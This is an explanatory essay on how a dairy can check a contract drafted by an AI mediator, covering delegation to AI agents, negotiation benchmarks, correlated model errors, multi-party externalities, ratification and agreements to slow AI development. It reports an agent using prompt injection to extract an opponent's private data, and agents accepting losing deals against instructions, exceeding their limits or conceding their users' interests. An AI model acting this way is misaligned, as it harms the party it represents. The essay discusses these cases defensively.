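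Sealed votes also protect the dairy. Adri, the AI mediator for small disputes, shows each party the other's vote. If a mediator did this for several proposals in a row, the supermarket could vote no each time and see how the dairy voted, without any risk of having to sign. The companies could instead vote through software that announced only whether both had accepted, with two acceptances being binding. The supermarket would then learn nothing by voting no, and could learn the dairy's vote only by voting yes to a contract it was willing to sign.

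The supermarket could still start with a low offer and raise it until the dairy accepts. If it started at 340,000 euros and went up by 10,000 each time, the dairy would refuse seven offers and accept 410,000, a gain of 10,000. Steps of 1,000 would leave the dairy a gain of only 1,000, but the dairy would have to refuse 61 offers first. A limit on the number of rounds therefore makes sealed answers more effective. If the mediator might favour the supermarket, it mustn't see the separate votes either.

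The dairy can also commit itself to refusing small gains. Suppose a contract could gain the two companies anything from 0 to 40,000 euros between them, with every amount equally likely, and the supermarket always offers the least that the dairy will accept:

| Smallest gain the dairy accepts | Deals lost | Dairy's average gain | Share of combined gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Almost none | Almost nothing | Almost none |
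| 5,000 | 12.5% | 4,400 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 7,500 | 6% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 25% |
| 30,000 | 75% | 7,500 | 56% |

A minimum of 20,000 euros is best for the dairy, but a minimum of 10,000 gives it three quarters as much and wastes far less. This minimum has a different purpose from the margin for valuation errors. If the dairy needs an apparent gain of 20,000 just to expect to break even, it has to ask for more to keep a real gain.

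The supermarket also has to believe the commitment. If it makes a final offer of 401,000 euros anyway, the dairy loses 1,000 by refusing. Yamaguchi's model excludes such threats because a party that receives a slightly worse price than it insisted on would still gain by accepting. The dairy could make its threat more believable by giving its delegate a minimum that the delegate can't change, or by having its owners adopt a written rule. If the supermarket comes back every year, the dairy also has a reason to hold firm, because losing 1,000 euros once is worth it to gain 10,000 in later years.

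The supermarket can make the same commitment. If each company insists on a gain of at least 10,000 euros, every contract with a combined gain below 20,000 euros fails, which is half of the contracts in this example.

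## Letting an AI agent run the check

To judge one contract, the dairy has filled in a table of weights, read dozens of pages, estimated two probabilities and worked out a margin to allow for how the mediator chose the draft. An AI delegate could do much of this in minutes and repeat it for every new draft. But the dairy ran the check so that it wouldn't have to trust the mediator, and using a delegate would mean having to trust the delegate.

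### Dividing up the work

Most steps include some work for a spreadsheet, some for a language model or a careful human reader, and some that only the dairy can do:

| Step | Plain arithmetic | Language model | The dairy's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fallback | Subtract transport, interest and the risk of not being paid | Find offers and expiry dates in the correspondence | Whether it would really sell to the wholesaler |
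| 2. Preferences | Add up the weights and test them for contradictions | Ask the questions and record the answers | The weights |
| 3. Terms | Work out who pays what in each event | Find and quote every clause that moves money | Whether to accept a clause nobody can explain |
| 4. Conditional payments | Calculate the break-even probability | Gather evidence for a forecast | Which probability to act on |
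| 5. Presentation | Score the bare terms | Strip out the sales pitch | Whether a new fact justifies changing a figure |
| 6. Selection | Shrink the apparent gain | Find out how many drafts the mediator compared | What a typical draft is worth, and the smallest gain it will accept |

The arithmetic is the most reliable part, but it can't correct a wrong input. The dairy refused the supermarket's original contract because it was worth only

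370,000 − 0.25 × 60,000 + 0.4 × 100,000 = 395,000 euros.

If a model had copied the shortfall penalty as 6,000 euros, the same formula would have given 408,500, and the spreadsheet would have shown signing as the better option. The delegate should put next to each figure the contract sentence it came from.

The weights are the riskiest part of the check to hand to an agent. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and a Claude agent chatted with each of them for about five minutes before trading on their behalf. The employees also ranked ten books. The agents' rankings matched theirs on 61% of pairs, where guessing would match 50%. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it means that an agent given a random pair of the books would pick the wrong one 39% of the time. The market fell short mainly because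 the agents knew too little about their people. How the agents traded mattered much less.

### Money-losing contracts in a supply-chain study

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu of the University of Connecticut measured how often AI agents accept a contract that loses money for the party they represent. A seller could make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer could resell it for $60. They bargained for up to ten rounds over a quantity and a total payment, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40, with a standard deviation of 10 either way.

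The seller only has to check that the payment is at least 30 dollars times the quantity. The buyer's check is harder. If demand averages 80 units and the buyer orders 80, it sells only about 76 on average, because it has units left over when demand is below 80 and runs out when demand is above 80. At 60 dollars each, its expected revenue is about 4,560 dollars. A buyer that multiplied 60 by 80 would get 4,800, and might agree to pay 4,700 and lose about 140 on average.

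The study comprised 9,840 negotiations, including variants in which the agents exchanged only numbers or faced a model from another company. The figures below come from the 2,160 negotiations in the main experiment, where each of nine models played both sides:

| Tier | Models | Agreements that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |
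| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 19.2% |

Nearly all the bad contracts came from the two models that don't reason before they answer, GPT-4o-mini (a rate of 36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model that does reason, had a rate of 2.9%. In 109 of the 138 bad contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue, often while sounding confident.

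Flagship models made this mistake in none of 720 negotiations, but their true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. When flagships from different companies faced each other, 3 of 1,440 contracts lost money, all with Qwen3-Max selling. In the experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept a losing price.

Liang and Xu recommend that a program recalculate both sides' profits before a contract takes effect. The program catches contracts that an agent accepted even though its party told it to refuse them, whether the agent miscalculated, skipped the check or ignored its instructions. Tracking the total gain wouldn't reveal the problem, because a bad price mostly moves money from one side to the other. Bad contracts therefore accounted for only 12% of the gains that the agents failed to achieve.

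The study calls the program essential for baseline models and suggests lighter monitoring for stronger ones. But it seems better to keep the program for every model, given how little computation a multiplication takes and what happened with Claude Sonnet 5. However, a program that checks both sides needs both sides' private figures, so the dairy should run its own program and check only its own profit.

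The prompts gave the agents the formula for each side's profit, the production cost, the resale price, the demand probabilities and the rule that they could not accept a loss. The fallback was worth zero and there were no clauses to interpret, so most of the check was already done. The study therefore measures mistakes in the last step, and an agent that also has to do the earlier steps has more chances to go wrong. Commercial systems may make fewer mistakes because they use approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off, which the researchers deliberately left out.

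Even a contract with only two numbers can lead a program to a wrong result. In four cases, GPT-4o-mini entered a price per unit where the total payment belonged. A program that took 45 dollars as the total payment for 80 units would report a large loss for the seller. The dairy's program should check that each figure is plausible before using it.

### Checking messages before delivery

A program can also check each message during the talks. Google's Agent2Agent protocol is a standard that lets AI agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks. It covers how a message travels, but not whether the message makes sense as a move in a negotiation. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, a proposal from the University of Oxford, add a layer between the agents that works like this:

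1. The parties choose a procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, and a file lists its rules. For example, the deadline can't change, and the two sides' shares of an issue can't add up to more than 100%.
2. The layer tests every message against the rules before delivery.
3. If a message breaks a firm rule, the layer returns it to the sender with an error notice.
4. If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, the layer delivers it with a note attached.
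5. The layer keeps a record of every message and test.

The layer would attach notes to every concession in ordinary bargaining if it treated any offer worse for the sender than its previous one as a possible mistake. None of the published bargaining rules compares an offer with the sender's fallback, and the layer could do so only if the dairy disclosed its fallback figure, which it wants to keep secret. The dairy therefore still needs its own check, although the layer can keep the procedure orderly.

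Albayaydh and Zhao tested the layer on two small models from Meta. Two agents divided 100 units each of A and B. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Splitting both goods equally gives a total of 300 points, while giving each agent the good it prefers gives 400. The table shows the average share of those 400 points in the negotiations that succeeded, with standard deviations in brackets:

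| Procedure | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75% (10) | 76% (9) |
| Fixed message format | 76% (15) | 84% (7) |
| Fixed format and checking layer | 78% (8) | 83% (6) |

With the fixed format, every negotiation ended in agreement. The layer barely changed the average, but it made the smaller model's results more consistent. The larger model's results also became more consistent, but with only 30 negotiations per cell, that could easily be chance.

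A rule-checker needs messages in a form it can read. In free conversation, the researchers' own software missed some agreements. Three of the smaller model's 30 negotiations looked like failures, but two had ended in agreement. In one of those two, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms instead of on a separate line.

The models also bid in sealed auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so it is best to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. The right bidder won all 60 auctions, so somebody who checked only who won would not have noticed that the two models bid differently. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner always bid its true value, but with Llama 3.1 8B it did so in only one of 30 auctions, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Overbidding happened to do no harm there, but a bidder who offers 100 for something worth 90 loses money if somebody else bids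 95.

In one test, three agents, each knowing only its own costs, had six rounds to agree on exactly the same division of five tasks. They succeeded once in 24 attempts, and that division achieved only 52% of the possible efficiency. The researchers then used up their daily allowance of model calls before they could test the checking layer. A programming error had also given the agents the strict message format in what was meant to be free conversation, and nobody had saved the transcripts. The result suggests that small models struggle to get three parties to agree, but it isn't evidence for or against the layer.

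### What the rate of agreement hides

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often an agent reaches a deal, which its seller may advertise, is a poor measure of how well it negotiates. In the paper's test, TERMS-Bench, each model bargains over a price with a simulated opponent whose limit, urgency and attitude the researchers know. In a third of the 1,800 negotiations per model, no price suits both sides, so the right result is no deal.

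TERMS-Bench measures how much of the available gain the agent gets, both overall and when it reaches a deal. It also measures how often the agent closes possible deals, how often it closes deals it should refuse, how well it judges its opponent, and how often it breaks a serious rule, such as making an offer beyond its own limit. A selection of the results:

| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of the available gain | Negotiations with a serious violation |
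|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 0% |
| Simple rule: each offer moves 30% closer to the agent's limit | 99.9% | 39% | 0% |

Doubao closed the most deals of the 13 models but got much less from them than Claude did. GLM-5.1 never closed a deal it should have refused, but it sometimes made offers beyond its own limit when no deal was possible, and it avoided a loss only because the opponent didn't accept them. A dairy that checked only signed contracts would miss these offers.

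Every model got a smaller share when the opponent's tone gave accurate hints about its attitude. The drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, though the smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers think a friendly tone led the models to concede too much.

Another version of the test adds the costs of running a business. A merchant agent buys *n* units at price *p*, resells them at *v* each, pays *c* per unit for delivery and *h* in overheads, and earns *o* if it walks away. The most it should pay is

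*p* = *v* − *c* − (*h* + *o*)/*n*.

For 20 units that resell at 50 dollars each, with delivery at 8 dollars per unit, overheads of 100 dollars and a fallback worth 60 dollars, the limit is 34 dollars per unit. GPT-4o-mini lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed in this version, but it never broke a serious rule in the basic version, where it received its limit as a single number. The two versions differ in other ways, but the contrast supports calculating the limit outside the model and giving the model the result.

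### Where the trust goes

If an AI delegate runs the check, the dairy depends on the delegate's reading of the contract. This is better than depending on the mediator if the delegate has a smaller task, works only for the dairy, and produces a result the dairy can recompute.

Checking a contract is a smaller task than negotiating one because the checker doesn't have to find good terms or persuade anybody. It can also work from the terms alone, without reading the supermarket's messages, which protects against both sales talk and manipulation. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School covering more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one of them, an agent tried *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in a message, to make its opponent reveal private information. If only a separate checker knows the dairy's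 fallback value, the agent that talks to the supermarket can't leak it. Somebody could still hide instructions in the contract itself, so the checker shouldn't be able to send messages or sign anything.

A delegate may not work only for the dairy, even if the account is in the dairy's name. If the company that runs the delegate earns a commission on signed contracts, it has the same reason to favour a signature as the mediator's company does. Charging a fixed fee instead of a commission removes that reason.

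Recomputing works if the delegate returns a sheet with a quotation, a figure and a formula for each clause. If five of the sheet's 50 rows are wrong and the dairy checks ten at random, it has a 69% chance of finding at least one error. If only one row is wrong, the chance is 20%, so it makes sense to start with the rows that involve the most money. A clause the delegate left out won't be on the sheet, so the dairy can find it only by reading the contract.

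#### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model adds much less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. Two excellent models may therefore make fewer errors than two mediocre ones, but have a larger share of those errors in common.

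*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8% when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 32% when it is 0.2. Some of the correlation between the models may be due to unlikely events, which make all forecasters wrong together.

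The choice of models can greatly affect how many of one model's mistakes a second model catches. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined answers to hard science questions where at least one of two models was wrong. The share of these cases in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47% across four example pairs. If two models each misread 10% of clauses, and always agree when both are wrong, the second would miss about 64% of the first one's mistakes at the 47% rate and about 4% at the 2% rate.

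Shared errors are especially harmful when the mediator has searched for the draft. Take the earlier example in which the best of 100 drafts appears to gain the dairy 50,000 euros but is really worth no more than the fallback. If the mediator's model made the first valuation and the dairy's delegate makes a second one, with errors of the same size, the result depends on how closely their errors match:

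| Errors of the second valuation | Gain it shows on average |
|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 50,000 |
| Correlated like AI forecasts (0.77) | 39,000 |
| Correlated like human forecasts (0.2) | 10,000 |
| Independent | 0 |

Nobody has shown that models' errors about contracts are as closely correlated as their forecasting errors, so the second row is only an illustration. The dairy should at least ask which model the mediator uses and choose a delegate that runs on another developer's model. It can also test both models on old contracts whose results it knows and count how often both get the same clause wrong.

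Using the same model to bargain for both sides can also favor one side. When Qwen3-Max played both buyer and seller in the supply-chain study, the buyer got 91% of the gain. When GPT-5.2 played both, the buyer got 38%. A seller like the dairy would do much better with GPT-5.2, although both agreements would pass its check.

#### Agents that prefer agreement

A delegate may also lean towards agreement without being paid to. 凤凰网 reports that some of the more cooperative agents in the book market deliberately accepted lower-ranked books so that every agent could bring one home for its user. That may suit an office book swap, but a checker that leans the same way could approve a contract worse than the fallback. The dairy can test for this by giving the delegate several contracts known to be worse than the fallback, some only slightly, and counting how many it approves.

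### What an agent owes its user

A lawyer or estate agent who negotiates for a client normally has a legal duty of loyalty to that client. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't owe such a duty or pay damages. If the dairy's delegate approved a ruinous contract, the dairy would probably have to claim against the company that supplied the delegate, whose terms of service might promise very little. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, an article in the legal trade press about Project Deal, concludes that markets run by agents are closer than the legal sector is ready for. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the policy and legal frameworks for such markets didn't exist yet.

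In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while keeping the outcome fair. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes the question as how a machine can be loyal to its client without overriding the other side. According to 凤凰网, the company is working on norms for negotiations between models and is considering how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of another agent. It has also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment, and the account relies on unnamed people who know about the work.

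For the dairy, it matters a great deal what "fair" means here. A rule against lying to the supermarket doesn't affect the check. A rule that gives weight to the supermarket's interests does. Suppose the original contract costs the dairy 5,000 euros compared with its fallback and gains the supermarket 35,000. A delegate that counted each euro for the supermarket as 20 cents would calculate

−5,000 + 0.2 × 35,000 = +2,000

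and approve the contract. A delegate can take fairness into account when it proposes terms, but when it runs the check it should count only the dairy's gain.

A signed document would help the dairy even without new laws. It could state the smallest acceptable gain, the deal breakers, which figures the delegate may not change, whether it may sign a deal, and when its authority ends. If something went wrong, the dairy and the supplier could check whether the delegate had exceeded its instructions. The supermarket shouldn't see the document, because it would reveal how little the dairy would accept.

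### When a person must decide

If the delegate asks about everything, the manager will soon approve its requests without reading them. The dairy can set a limit by comparing what a review costs with what it is likely to save. A review is worthwhile if

chance of a wrong approval × cost of the mistake × share of mistakes the reviewer catches > cost of the review.

Suppose the delegate wrongly approves 2% of contracts, and a manager's review catches half of these mistakes. If a mistake in a supply contract costs 20,000 euros, a review saves 200 euros on average, which justifies two hours of the manager's time at 60 euros an hour. If a mistake in an order of bottle caps costs 300 euros, a review saves only 3 euros on average, so the delegate can place the order alone. The limit should also apply to the total across orders, because a delegate that misreads a standard clause will probably misread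 it every time, and a thousand mistakes of 300 euros each would cost 300,000 euros.

Whatever the amount, a person should decide if:

- **The answer depends on a preference nobody has recorded.** The delegate can discover that exclusivity would end the sales to the village shops, but only the owners know what those customers mean to them beyond the 10,000 euros.
- **The delegate wants to change a figure it was given.** It may report that the wholesaler has cut its price, but the dairy should confirm this before the fallback value changes.
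- **The verdict flips within the plausible range.** The original contract passes if the chance of the bonus is 50% and fails if it is 40%, so somebody has to choose which estimate to act on.
- **Two checkers disagree about a clause.** A person should read the clause, because a majority vote among models with similar errors proves little.
- **The worst case is more than the dairy could survive.** A positive average gain is no comfort if one bad year would close the business.
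- **A clause has no limit on what the dairy might owe, or the delegate can't explain it with an example in figures.**
- **The text changes after the check.** If only the delivery address is different, this takes a minute, but the person should compare the two versions with a program and not rely on the supermarket's list of changes.

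## Several parties, and parties made up of many people

If the supermarket is also negotiating with other dairies, the contracts those dairies sign may change what the wholesaler pays, which the dairy has so far treated as fixed at 400,000 euros. People within the dairy may also want different things, though it has so far treated its preferences as one person's. For example, a contract that suits the sales staff may be a disaster for the people who run the plant.

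### A fallback that depends on the others

Suppose A, B and C are discussing a joint agreement:

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nobody agrees | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B and C agree without A | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A's fallback is worth 3 if its refusal ends the talks, but only 1 if B and C carry on without it. If A is certain that they would, it should accept anything above 1, even an offer of 2, which is less than it gets if nobody agrees. If it puts the chance of the side deal at q, its fallback is worth

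3(1 − q) + 1q = 3 − 2q,

so it should accept an offer of 2 only if q is above 50%.

The threat of a side deal also changes how the parties divide the 15 that the full agreement is worth. With the threat, B and C can offer A slightly more than 1 instead of slightly more than 3, and keep almost 14 between them instead of almost 12. A has reason to believe the threat, because B and C would each get 4 from the side deal and only 3 without any agreement. Now suppose B could make such a deal with either A or C, but A and C couldn't make one together. B could threaten to leave each of them out, offer each slightly more than 1 and keep almost 13.

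Economists call the effect of a deal on someone outside it an *externality*. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies a proposer who makes offers to several parties. Each party's fallback is what it would get by refusing while everyone else accepted. The proposer keeps the total value minus the sum of these fallbacks, so it can profit by lowering them even if the total shrinks.

In one of Segal's examples, a monopolist pays customers to promise not to buy from a rival. Each signature makes the rival less likely to enter the market, which hurts the customers who haven't signed. The dairy could face a similar problem. Suppose it and two neighbours each earn 400,000 euros from the wholesaler, which needs at least two of them to keep its lorry running. A dairy left on its own would have to make cheese instead and would earn 350,000. The supermarket offers each dairy an exclusive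 contract worth 351,000. A dairy that expects both neighbours to sign gains 1,000 by signing too. All three can therefore run the check correctly, sign, and each end up 49,000 euros worse off than before the supermarket's offer. If each expects the others to refuse, all three refuse and keep their 400,000.

Even if the dairies aren't pessimistic, the supermarket can offer the first dairy 401,000, then the second the same. The third is now on its own and has to take 351,000. As in this example, Genicot and Ray (2003) assume in *Contracts and Externalities* that a party's fallback is better when more of the others remain free. In their model, the proposer first makes good offers to several parties at once, then approaches the rest one by one with offers close to the lowest fallback of all. Genicot and Ray find that if the proposer can keep coming back, the parties can sometimes hold out for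 a while, but they eventually give in and get less than if everyone had stayed free.

An agreement can also improve the fallback of a party that stays out. If two dairies signed and the wholesaler, now short of milk, raised its price to 430,000, the third would refuse a contract worth 420,000. Each dairy would rather be the one that holds out, so the supermarket can't sign all three at 420,000, although all three would prefer that to 400,000. Bloch and Gomes (2006), in *Contracting with externalities and outside options*, show that the parties in their model reach efficient agreements when fallbacks don't depend on what others do, unless the parties fail to coordinate, but that agreements may be inefficient when fallbacks do depend on what others do.

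*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) finds that when a sale would do enough harm to the other potential buyers, the seller earns the most by taking payments and keeping the object. For example, a country that would lose 10 if its rival got the weapon might pay up to 10 to prevent the sale.

Other parties' terms can change the value of the deal as well as the fallback. In another of Segal's examples, a supplier sells to two firms, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity. The three companies together earn the most if the firms buy ½ in total, for example ¼ each. But once the first firm has paid for its ¼, the supplier and the second firm do better by secretly agreeing that the second firm will buy ⅜. The price then falls from ½ to ⅜, and the first firm's goods lose a quarter of their value. A mediator that negotiates with each party in private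 makes such secret agreements easier to arrange.

AI agents might be able to make threats that people can't. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that credibly commit in advance to their demands and to what they'll do if bargaining fails. The model has only two agents and no private information. If there were three agents and one could prove it was bound to sign the side deal, A would have no reason to hope for its fallback of 3.

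Before the dairy accepts a figure for its fallback, it should therefore ask:

- Does the figure assume that the neighbours also refuse, or that they sign?
- Would they gain by signing without us?
- Have they actually signed, or do we only have the mediator's word? A mediator could tell each dairy that the other two had agreed.
- Can we make our answer depend on theirs? If competition law allows it, the three dairies could promise each other to refuse anything below 400,000.

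### When a party has no single score function

Suppose a package affects three departments of a company like this:

| Department | Effect of the package |
|---|---|
| Sales | +2 |
| Finance | +2 |
| Production | −6 |
| **Total** | **−2** |

Two of the three departments vote for it, but the company loses 2 overall. If the figures are in money, the owners should go by the total and refuse. A vote can also reject a package that would benefit the company. A package worth +6, −2 and −2 loses by two votes to one, even though the department that gains 6 could pay each of the others 2.5 and still gain 1. Payments like these can't make the first package acceptable to all three departments, because the winners gain only 4 in total and the loser needs 6.

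A union or a state often has no common unit for adding up its members' gains and losses. Its votes may not even produce a consistent ranking. Suppose the dairy's departments rank their options as follows:

| Department | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Contract | Wholesaler | Cheese |
| Finance | Wholesaler | Cheese | Contract |
| Production | Cheese | Contract | Wholesaler |

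A majority prefers the contract to the wholesaler, a majority prefers the wholesaler to cheese, and a majority prefers cheese to the contract. This is Condorcet's paradox. No score function can reproduce these votes, because the contract would need a higher score than itself. The order of voting then decides the result. If the dairy compares the contract with the wholesaler and then the winner with cheese, it will make cheese. If it starts with the wholesaler and cheese, it will sign the contract. An AI delegate that reports what "the company" wants has therefore chosen either somebody's preferences or a voting rule, and the dairy should know which it chose.

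### Ratification as a second check

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes negotiation between groups as a game on two levels. At the first level, negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At the second, each group decides separately whether to ratify it, either by a formal vote or by cooperating or refusing to. The model covers unions and employers as well as states. Each group can only accept or reject the agreement, because any amendment reopens the talks. Its members, like the dairy, must therefore choose between this deal and whatever follows a refusal.

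Putnam calls the set of agreements that a group would ratify its *win-set*. Suppose the dairy's five owners would accept no less than 401,000, 402,000, 403,000, 406,000 and 412,000 euros respectively. Under majority rule, the dairy ratifies any contract worth at least 403,000. If four owners have to agree, it needs 406,000. The stricter rule lets the dairy's negotiator say truthfully that an offer below 406,000 would not pass. But if the supermarket can pay only 405,000, the rule blocks a contract that three owners would accept. American negotiators used this kind of pressure over the Panama Canal when they warned Panama that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

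A stricter vote doesn't always protect the minority. The package worth +2, +2 and −6 passes even if the company requires a two-thirds majority.

One of Putnam's examples of failed ratification involves the American Selling Price, a rule that set the duty on certain imports according to the price of competing American goods. If an imported chemical cost 60 dollars and its American equivalent cost 100, a 40% duty came to 40 dollars instead of 24. American negotiators agreed to abolish the rule during the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, but Congress didn't ratify the change. Putnam calls this *involuntary defection*, because the negotiators couldn't deliver what they had promised. Involuntary defection can be hard for outsiders to distinguish from deliberate cheating, which a government may disguise as a lost vote.

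The dairy can account for the risk that the other side won't ratify the agreement. Suppose a contract would gain it 20,000 euros if the supermarket's board approves. If the board refuses, the wholesaler will have found another supplier, and the dairy will have to make cheese instead, losing 50,000 euros. It should give up the wholesaler only if the chance of approval is above 50/70, or about 71%. It would do better to keep the wholesaler's offer open until the board has voted.

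Divisions inside a group can also make an agreement possible. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to free its oil prices. Putnam finds that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that other countries were demanding, and used that foreign pressure to win the argument at home. A mediator that gave each state a single score function might have missed the deal.

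### Agreements to slow AI development

Both complications affect proposals to slow down AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps in September:

| Step | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's | One company at a time; Anthropic committed to it alone |
| Companies in democracies set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | The leading developers, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult |
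| Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate | Rival states, which must also be able to verify compliance |

For the second and third steps, the fallback depends on who else slows down. Suppose each of three developers gets 5 if all slow down and 3 if all race, but 6 if it races while the other two slow down. A developer that expects all three to race without the agreement would gain 2 by signing, but one that expects the others to slow down anyway would lose 1, so it refuses. A clause that delays the agreement until all three have signed can remove this temptation, because if one refuses, all three race.

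The clause works less well with more signatories. If each is independently 95% likely to sign, the chance that all of them sign is 74% with six signatories and 36% with twenty. The clause also doesn't deter a developer from signing and then racing in secret, which again has a payoff of 6. Amodei regards the embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any such commitment.

Valuing the fallback also means forecasting a race that nobody has run before. Suppose three developers are racing, and the winner gets 90 while the other two get nothing. An agreement would give each of them 35. If each thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, each values the race at 45 and refuses the agreement, although three equal competitors would average 30. If the race might also end in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, these overconfident developers would sign only if they put the chance of disaster above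 about 22%.

Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Yet he rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone who thought those states would also stop, or that such a swarm was unlikely, could reach a different decision using the same acceptance rule.

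The people who sign an agreement are only a few of those it affects. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The one-page text provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord was voluntary and did not itself slow development.

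A binding slowdown would affect far more people than those who sign it. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, so patients could die because of a delay, while a reckless race could harm people who never use AI. Neither group would check or sign the agreement. A slowdown might also benefit the leading companies by preserving their lead. If a legislature had to approve the agreement, voters would have some influence, but only in that country. In other countries, approval may depend on someone else. Putnam notes that Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which limited warships.

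An AI mediator could help developers reach an agreement when they don't want to reveal how advanced their systems are or how long a delay they would accept. They might tell a mediator that could keep this information secret, as in Forethought's design. Suppose developer A will delay its next model if at least one other developer does, and B and C will each delay if both of the others do. Nobody wants to go first, but a mediator that holds all three pledges can check that they are compatible and announce that all three take effect. If C secretly insists that a fourth developer also delay, C's pledge fails, then B's, then A's. The mediator announces only that there is no deal, so B can't tell whether A or C was the obstacle. The mediator could also test each draft against what different legislatures and ministries are likely to ratify.

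Judging the resulting agreement would be much harder. A dairy that signs ten supply contracts can expect some of its errors to cancel out and can learn from the rest, but a state may get only one chance to judge this race. It has few past cases to test its forecasters on, and no court can compel a rival power to comply. The mediator would probably run on a model from one of the companies the agreement would bind, and each party's delegate might too. Even if every signatory checked the agreement accurately, those checks would leave out everyone who doesn't sign. Mediation therefore seems more promising here for finding possible terms than for showing that accepting them is wise.

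States can more easily agree on terms that look worthwhile under almost any forecast. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expects to win the AI race can accept an incident channel as readily as one that expects a disaster, because the channel requires little of either country and doesn't make them slow down.
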